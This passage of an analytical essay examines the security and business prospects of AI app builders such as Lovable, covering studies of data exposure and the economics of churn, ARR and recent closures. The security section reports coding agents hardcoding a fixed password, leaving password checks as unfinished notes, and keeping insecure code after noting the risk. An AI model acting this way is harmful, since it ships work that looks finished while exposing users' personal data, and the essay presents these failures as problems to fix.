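| Deng and colleagues | 200 apps in use | 182 (91%) had at least one flaw | No |
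| UpGuard, in Abbi Labs | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | 16,326 (5%) had open tables, 9,104 of them with personal data | Yes |
| Crissy Field, in Cornelißen | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 7,403 (21%) sent out email addresses without a login | Yes |

The highest rate here comes from the academic study, even though security companies gain from alarming numbers. The rates differ mostly because the searches counted different things. Deng and colleagues counted every flaw that an attacker could exploit, and rated about two-thirds of them high or critical. Crissy Field tested only what a site sends to a visitor who hasn't logged in. It found that 71% of the projects sent some database records, but many of those could be harmless, such as a salon's price list. The 21% that sent email addresses is a better guide to harmful exposure. Some of those addresses may be meant for the public,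 but the exposed data also included more than 80,000 profiles from one forum and over 200,000 chat messages.

Red Access mostly found a problem with settings. Some tools made new apps public by default, and the exposed data included a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations. Masad replied that people can expect a public app to be accessible and can make it private with one click. Base44 said owners had deliberately made two of the apps public. Both replies could be true of many apps on the list, but making apps private by default would protect customers who never thought about the setting.

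None of this shows that AI writes less secure apps than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that direct comparisons of security remain few and narrow. Many studies have no human baseline. *Broken by Default* (2026), for instance, found flaws in 55.8% of the code that seven older models wrote, but it tested short pieces of code and didn't compare them with code people wrote for the same tasks.

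*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the better comparisons. It matched AI-written code with older human code from the same projects and ran a security scanner on both. The AI code triggered 10.04 alerts per 1,000 lines and the human code 13.56, while high-risk alerts were about equal. But programmers had chosen the AI code and often edited it before using it. The result suggests that AI code can be about as safe as human code when someone competent looks after it, which a user who can't program is unable to do.

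A fair test of app builders would include small-business sites that freelancers built by hand, audited as thoroughly as Deng and colleagues audited their own sample. Those sites might do badly too. Some of the open databases UpGuard found weren't built with AI, so the mistake isn't unique to AI.

### Better models or better engineering

Deng and colleagues traced each flaw to its cause. They found that 55.5% came from security rules that nobody had stated, such as checking on the server that a user may see a record. Another 8.4% came from repairs. One agent, for example, responded to a login error by adding a way to log in with a fixed password written into the code. Repairs could also undo safe defaults. If the hairdresser's booking page comes up empty because the default blocks access, an agent told to make the bookings appear may open the table to everyone.

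Some agents left themselves notes to finish code later and never did. One app accepted any password because it had a note to add the password check later instead of the check itself. It would be easy to write a program that stops apps with such notes from being published.

To find out what helps, the researchers took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to the point just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to do the same job again. They changed one thing at a time and ran each version 210 times:

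| What changed | Runs that recreated the flaw |
|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt) | 25.7% |
| A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% |
| Security guidance added to the harness | 11.9% |
| A request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| A request to review the changes | 23.8% |
| A detailed technical prompt | 45.7% |

Switching from the weakest model to the middle one helped a lot, but moving up to the strongest changed the result by at most one run. Adding either security guidance or a few words to the prompt cut the rate of recreated flaws by more than half, and an app builder can do either for every customer without telling them. These models are no longer the newest, and a later one might do better than Sol did. Still, the agents often seemed able to spot the risk already. In 90 of the 434 runs that recreated a flaw, the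 agent noted the risk but left the insecure code in place. The harness could stop the agent from finishing until it had dealt with the risk.

*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer security instruction. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 web apps twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. The added requirements reduced scanner findings from about 20 per app to between 13 and 14, and serious findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54. Nobody confirmed that attackers could exploit the reported flaws, and many were minor, such as missing security settings.

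The paragraph also led the agents to use about twice as many ready-made software packages to meet the requirements, and warnings about serious known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. Three packages and the code they rely on accounted for all the warnings that came only from newly added packages. The 12 apps that used only safer alternatives for the same jobs had no serious package warnings. That's a small sample, but an app builder could easily put a list of approved packages in its harness.

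Automatic scans also have limits. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), a smaller study of 12 programs, adding a security section to the prompt cut confirmed flaws from 51 to 24 and removed all the serious ones. But only testing by hand found the worst flaw. A scanner can detect an outdated package, but it can't determine whether a salon's assistant should be able to see clients' phone numbers. The agent could ask the hairdresser and turn the answer into a test.

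These measures would still leave many apps with security holes. The flawed apps in the audit had a median of six flaws each. Suppose an app has six places where such a flaw could arise, each going wrong independently at the rate in the replay experiment. Then 83% of apps built with the short prompt would have at least one flaw, as would about half of those built with the request for production-ready code. For only 5% of apps to have a flaw, each place would have to go wrong less than 1% of the time. The researchers didn't test several measures together, and no measure included a database that refuses access by default, so we don't know how close ordinary engineering could get to that.

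It's also fair to ask why the companies haven't done more. Palmer told Lovable about open databases in March 2025, and Crissy Field still found thousands in an archive that ran to September 2026. Some of those may belong to old sites that nobody has updated. But either Lovable put its effort elsewhere or the problem is harder to fix than adding a missing default.

The evidence doesn't yet support leaving experts out when building an app that holds strangers' personal data. That is an obstacle to the part of Lovable's future revenue that depends on its product working reliably without supervision. But it's weak evidence that only a capability leap can solve the problem, because simple measures have so far worked better than a stronger model. A large company can impose many of these measures itself, but the hairdresser depends on Lovable for them.

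## Whether app builders can keep their revenue

A third view is that the quality of the AI may not determine what app builders are worth. Even if AI is already capable enough, or becomes so next year, companies like Lovable could still fail to earn the profits needed to justify their valuations. Customers might leave once they have their website, and rivals might sell the same thing for less.

### Why good AI may not be enough

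Acorn, the invented app builder, uses a model it buys from a frontier lab, and any rival can buy the same model on the same day. If Acorn's product improves because the model does, every competitor's product improves too. The lab may also compete with Acorn. Google, for example, supplies Lovable with Gemini and also makes Google AI Studio, which built the school-trip app.

At least one company has stopped building its own agent for this kind of reason. Expo, which makes tools for building phone apps, closed the trial version of a web-based app-building agent after July 31, 2026. It decided it could do more by connecting its services to agents people already use, and told customers to continue with Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Expo wrote that this matched feedback from its trial users, some of whom were not technical.

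A model maker can also buy an app builder's tool. *Elon Musk Recodes, Renames Cursor After Rs 6 Lakh Crore Acquisition* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which makes the Grok models, paid $60 billion for Cursor, a coding tool popular with professional programmers, and renamed it Grok Build on November 30. This supports the worry that labs want to own the product as well as the model. But the high price also casts doubt on the idea that any lab could copy Cursor.

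The app builders answer that they sell much more than generated code. *Mark Cuban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the investor argued in July that Lovable and Replit can survive Anthropic and OpenAI by owning how their customers work. Hosting is a large part of this. GeekRadar's *Anything is closing its app builder. Hosted apps go offline January 4* (2026) gives the example of a small booking app. A customer who leaves can take the code for the booking page and the records of past bookings, but the link in a client's confirmation email still has to lead to a running site that can read those records. Payments also have to keep working during the move. A customer might stay for years just to avoid this work.

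Selling to large companies also helps protect an app builder's revenue, because they tend to sign longer contracts and want controls over who can build what. A well-known name brings in customers cheaply too. But Verna, who runs growth at Lovable, gives much of the credit for its growth to the market, which Lovable's rivals share. She points out that Dropbox and SurveyMonkey didn't grow like this when she ran growth there.

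Lovable is also trying to be useful after an app launches. In September it made its chat free, partly so that customers could use it on apps they already had online. It also bought Sutro, a startup whose staff will work on helping Lovable's customers understand the software they build. Both moves could give the hairdresser a reason to come back, although free chats increase Lovable's spending on AI models.

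### How ARR can mislead

ARR is last month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, on the assumption that the same revenue will arrive every month for a year. That assumption is usually close to true for accounting software, since few businesses switch often. But if the hairdresser pays $25 for one month, builds the site and cancels, the $25 adds $300 to that month's ARR.

Credits can make the error bigger. Suppose customers are excited about a new model and buy an extra $100,000 of credits from Acorn in one month. If Acorn counts those purchases as recurring, its ARR rises from $3 million to $4.2 million. At 20 times ARR, that adds $24 million to its valuation, even if nobody buys extra credits again.

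The app builder Anything, which is now closing, reported $2 million in annualized revenue within two weeks of its 2025 launch (Faisal, 2026, *Vibe-Coding Startup Anything Shuts Down Its AI App Builder*). Two weeks of sales at that rate would bring in about $77,000. Investors valued the company at $100 million that year, or 50 times that annualized figure.

Another problem is that companies can start counting a contract in ARR at different times. If a bank agrees in October to give 1,000 employees an app builder next spring, one company might count the contract immediately and another might wait for the first payment. Two companies with the same ARR may therefore be receiving very different amounts of money. Chang (2026), in *AI startups face scrutiny over revenue metrics used to promote rapid growth*, reported that founders and investors were questioning whether AI startups clearly separate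 active business from contracts like this one.

### What churn does to a growing company

Even when a company reports ARR honestly, investors can't tell from it how long customers will stay. Acorn earns $25 a month from each customer and keeps $12.50 after paying for models and hosting. The table shows how its prospects depend on churn.

| Customers lost each month | Customers left after a year | Average stay | Gross profit from an average customer |
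|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78% | 50 months | $625 |
| 5% | 54% | 20 months | $250 |
| 10% | 28% | 10 months | $125 |
| 20% | 7% | 5 months | $63 |

If Acorn spends $150 on advertising and free trials to win each customer, it makes $100 per customer when churn is 5% a month and loses $25 when churn is 10%, even if the AI is equally good in both cases.

Fast growth can hide this for a while. If Acorn starts from nothing, wins 1,000 customers every month and loses 10% of them a month, it has about 7,200 customers after one year and 9,200 after two. It can never have more than 10,000, because at that size it loses as many as it gains. Its growth slows to 28% in the second year, even though its product hasn't changed and it still wins 1,000 customers a month.

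High churn in a company's first months can also overstate how many customers it will lose later. Suppose half of Acorn's 10,000 customers are only trying the product, and 30% of them leave each month, while 2% of the others do. Acorn loses 16% of its customers in the first month. If that rate continued, 12% would remain after a year. But most of the customers who were only trying the product leave early, so 40% remain after a year, and Acorn is then losing about 2.5% a month. To judge a young app builder, an investor would want to know how many of the customers who signed up in each month are still paying a year later.

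If Lovable loses 5% of its revenue a month, it would need to add about $760 million of new ARR in the first year to grow by 53% a year, the rate in the earlier valuation example. If it loses 10% a month, it would need to add about $1.2 billion, twice its present ARR.

### What Lovable's figures reveal about retention

In November 2025 TechCrunch cited a Barclays estimate that traffic to Lovable had fallen 40% from its peak by September. Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, told TechCrunch that retention remained strong, with net dollar retention above 100%. That means existing customers as a group were spending more than before, even after subtracting those who had left. The fall in traffic was a poor guide to revenue, since traffic includes people who visit once out of curiosity and never pay, and Lovable's ARR doubled between July and November 2025.

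Net dollar retention can exceed 100% even when many customers leave. If 100 customers each pay $25 a month, and half cancel while the other half increase their spending to $52, monthly revenue rises from $2,500 to $2,600 and net dollar retention is 104%. Lovable was also only a year old at the time, so very few of its customers could have been paying for a full year. That makes the figure weak evidence of how long customers stay.

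Evidence from 2026 is indirect. The number of new projects created on Lovable each week seems to have fallen since March, while revenue growth slowed. That looks a bit like Acorn's second year, when a steady number of new customers mostly replaced those who left. But the number of new projects doesn't measure the number of new customers, and the fall may not be real, so this is only weak evidence.

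Most projects probably bring in little revenue from hosting. Lovable had counted 50 million projects by July, according to JDN's *L'objectif de Lovable est de devenir le cofondateur de votre start-up* (2026). Spread across those projects, November's billion monthly visits would average at most 20 each, and a few popular apps probably receive most of them. A hairdresser whose site gets 20 visits a month may soon stop paying.

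Some customers leave because their businesses fail. Quicktables, which Brodzinski found had been quietly sold, may be one example. Lovable can lose such customers no matter how good its AI is, although better AI might help some of their businesses survive.

Observers have questioned Lovable's own figures (Colliander, 2026, *Lovable-konkurrent lägger ned*). In October, a partner at the venture capital firm Northzone also warned of a sharp correction in the valuations of Swedish AI companies. Neither is evidence that Lovable's reported ARR of $600 million is false, but even an accurate figure doesn't show how much of that revenue Lovable will still have next year.

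### The companies that closed

Builder.ai, a private London company backed by Microsoft, offered to make apps with AI, though human programmers did much of the work. It collapsed in May 2025. Bloomberg reported that its 2024 sales were about a quarter of the $220 million it had told lenders to expect. In *The Rise and Fall of Builder.ai*, Negi (2026) blames the company's own hype. Builder.ai worked quite differently from Lovable, so its failure is a better warning about unaudited figures than about today's app builders.

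The closures of 2026 are more relevant. PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026) names three companies, Mocha, Rocket and Anything.

Mocha announced in May that it would close on August 1. Its founders blamed the costs of winning customers in a crowded market, buying AI tokens and providing support, according to *8 Best Mocha Alternatives in 2026 (After the Shutdown)* (Grubba, 2026). They couldn't keep up with those costs without raising more money. Grubba's article promotes Crevio, a competing product, but the founders had little reason to invent these problems.

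Better and cheaper models would have reduced two of Mocha's three costs, since tokens would cost less and customers would need less help with broken apps. They would not have reduced competition for customers, and might have increased it by making it easier to start another app builder.

Mocha recommended that its customers move to Anything, which built a tool that copied their data and rewrote their code for its own system. Anything also gave each of them 20,000 credits to repair whatever broke. Its hosting ends on January 4, 2027, so any customers who moved there have to move again after about five months.

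Rocket, an Indian competitor of Lovable, told customers on November 28 that it would close on December 31. The company and the press explain the closure differently. The Indian news site Moneycontrol reported that Rocket had shown investors about $60 million of ARR, but that a review by the accounting firm EY found single-digit millions (Faisal, 2026, *Rocket.new to Shut Down on December 31 After $40-50 Million Fundraise Collapses*). The review reportedly also found inconsistencies in marketing costs, invoices and payments to suppliers. Investors then abandoned a funding round that would have valued Rocket at about $500 million.

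Rocket denies any mismatch between its bank deposits, its accounts and the revenue it reported. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the review never finished because the chief executive, Vishal Virani, developed a serious heart condition in late September. Colliander relays the spokesperson's account that investors canceled the funding round because of his illness, when Rocket had only a couple of months of cash left. The owners chose to close while Rocket could still pay what it owed.

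EY's review isn't public, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. But even if Rocket's account is accurate, its business was fragile. At $60 million of ARR, it would have been taking in about $5 million a month, so it could have run that short of cash only if its costs were very high or it had recently been much smaller. In September 2025 it had reported $4.5 million of ARR.

At the planned valuation, Rocket's investors would have paid about 8 times ARR if ARR was $60 million, compared with 22 times for Lovable. If ARR was really below $10 million, they would have paid more than 50 times. Investors seem to have been willing to pay much more per dollar of revenue at the market leader, which makes sense if they expected only a few app builders to survive.

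Anything emailed its customers on December 6, about a year after it was valued at $100 million, to say it would take the product "in a new direction." It didn't explain why. Customers can export their projects until March 4, two months after their sites go offline. The company is also closing the platform for AI agents that it launched in August. It had raised $11 million and spent $2 million on the Anything.com address.

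Rocket's customers may have to save their data separately from their code. GeekRadar's *Rocket.new is shutting down. Saving the code is only half the move* (2026) warns that the downloaded file for a booking form can leave out existing bookings. These closures might make other customers more careful about where they build.

All three companies closed while AI models were improving quickly, so better models weren't enough to save them. But many small companies fail in any fast-growing market, and these failures may help the survivors. Anything now sends its customers to Replit, and the two companies worked together so that Replit's agent can import those customers' projects. Replit gains customers without spending much to find them, which was one of the expenses Mocha couldn't afford.

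### What it costs to generate an app

An app builder's gross margin depends heavily on which model it uses. Vals AI publishes the cost of building each app in Vibe Code Bench as well as the scores. The last column below is the gross margin Acorn would make on a $25 subscription if the customer built one such app a month and hosting cost $2.50.

| Model | Score | Model cost per app | Acorn's gross margin |
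|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 1.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (newer version) | 74.6% | $0.58 | 88% |
| Muse Ember | 64.0% | $0.05 | 90% |

Switching from the best model to GPT-6.2 Sol lowers Acorn's quality by four points and raises its margin from almost nothing to an excellent level. Switching to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improves the margin only a little more, and about 54% more workflows fail than with Fable 5.2. Those extra failures would lead to repairs, support requests and cancellations, so the cheapest model might not be the most profitable.

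Lovable's real costs will differ because it matches each task to a suitable model, many requests are much smaller than a whole app, and customers who build more buy more credits. Even so, the table suggests its target of a 65% gross margin is realistic if customers are happy with a model slightly worse than the best.

Model prices are falling very quickly. Claude Fable 5, an older model, scores 75.3% and costs $41.71 per app, about 72 times as much as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for almost the same score. This greatly benefits an app builder that can keep its own prices where they are.

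Acorn's rivals get the same savings, though. Suppose everyone switches to GPT-6.2 Sol and competition pushes Acorn's subscription from $25 down to $10. The hairdresser pays less for a website, but Acorn's gross profit on each customer falls from $19.27 to $4.27. Its investors are much worse off, because Acorn now needs four and a half times as many customers to earn the same gross profit.

A lab has an additional advantage because it doesn't pay the retail price for its own model. PitchBook estimates that Anthropic has a gross margin of about 44%. If Fable 5.2 has an average margin, AI work priced at $22.13 costs the company about $12.39. Anthropic could then sell Acorn's product for $25 at a gross margin of 40%, compared with Acorn's 1.5%. Using computing power on this would leave less for its other customers, but Anthropic could afford to charge less than Acorn.

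App builders do have an advantage in being able to switch suppliers. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have the four highest scores in Vals AI's ranking, and cheaper Chinese models aren't far behind. A lab's own app builder will probably use only that lab's models, while Lovable can choose whichever is best or cheapest. As long as several labs have models of similar quality, no lab can charge Lovable much more than the others do.

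### Would a capability leap help app builders or replace them?

John Koetsier, a technology journalist, stopped using Anything a month before it announced its closure. He had used it to build HumanoidMegaHub, a site about humanoid robots. In October he found that the site's pages reached Google with no text in them, and then Anything had a series of failures, including a 24-hour outage.

*Anything is shutting down. Here's how i got out first* (Koetsier, 2026) describes how Koetsier moved the site with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5. The agent helped him transfer 2,733 robot profiles, 22,631 news articles and every user account to services he controls. The move took a few days, and he thinks that a year earlier a hired developer would have needed several weeks. His bill fell from more than $200 a month to about $55, not counting whatever he pays for Claude Code.

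Lovable offers its customers the same model, Opus 5.5, so a model that helps Lovable make better apps can also help its customers leave. Koetsier still pays for his site, but the money goes to the companies that host it.

For now, most customers would find this harder than Koetsier did. He says he "knows enough to be dangerous", but the first two exports of his database were wrong or empty, and after the move he had to deal with a fault in how the site connected to its database. The hairdresser might not notice an empty export until clients asked about missing bookings. One reader told Koetsier that "hosting, auth and the database glue were the product", which seems right for people like the hairdresser.

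This would change if agents could work reliably without supervision. The hairdresser could ask any good agent to move the site and trust that the bookings had moved with it. Such reliability would persuade a large company to run important systems on Lovable, but it would also make it easy for customers to build those systems elsewhere.

A hypothetical market shows how both effects could combine. Suppose customers spend $3 billion a year on app builders, and one company with a 20% share and a 50% gross margin earns $600 million in revenue and $300 million in gross profit. AI then becomes reliable without supervision, and spending rises fivefold to $15 billion. If competition cuts the company's share to 10% and its margin to 20%, its revenue rises to $1.5 billion but its gross profit is still $300 million. If its share falls to 10% but its margin stays at 50%, its gross profit rises to $750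 million. Revenue is the same in both cases, so investors who looked only at ARR would miss the difference in profit.

Which of these happens depends on what customers still need once the code is easy to produce. A large company would still want one place to control who can see the payroll, and a supplier to hold responsible when something goes wrong, and it might well pay Lovable for that. A hairdresser who only needs a booking page would have many cheaper choices, including a general assistant like ChatGPT that they may already pay for. So AI that works reliably without supervision would probably help app builders that have won large customers by then, and hurt those that mostly sell simple websites to individuals.

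Lovable's investors could also make money by selling the company, as Cursor's did. A lab that wanted Lovable's customers might pay a high price even if Lovable would struggle to maintain its margins on its own. But the lab would have less reason to pay once its own assistant could serve those customers as well as Lovable does.

AGI is a greater threat to app builders. An AI that could run most of the salon's business could also make whatever software it needed, so the hairdresser might never look for an app builder. Lovable wants to provide such an AI, but it would be competing with the labs that made the AI. Either leap is probably more dangerous for app builders than continued progress, in which models get cheaper and better but customers still need help with hosting and security.
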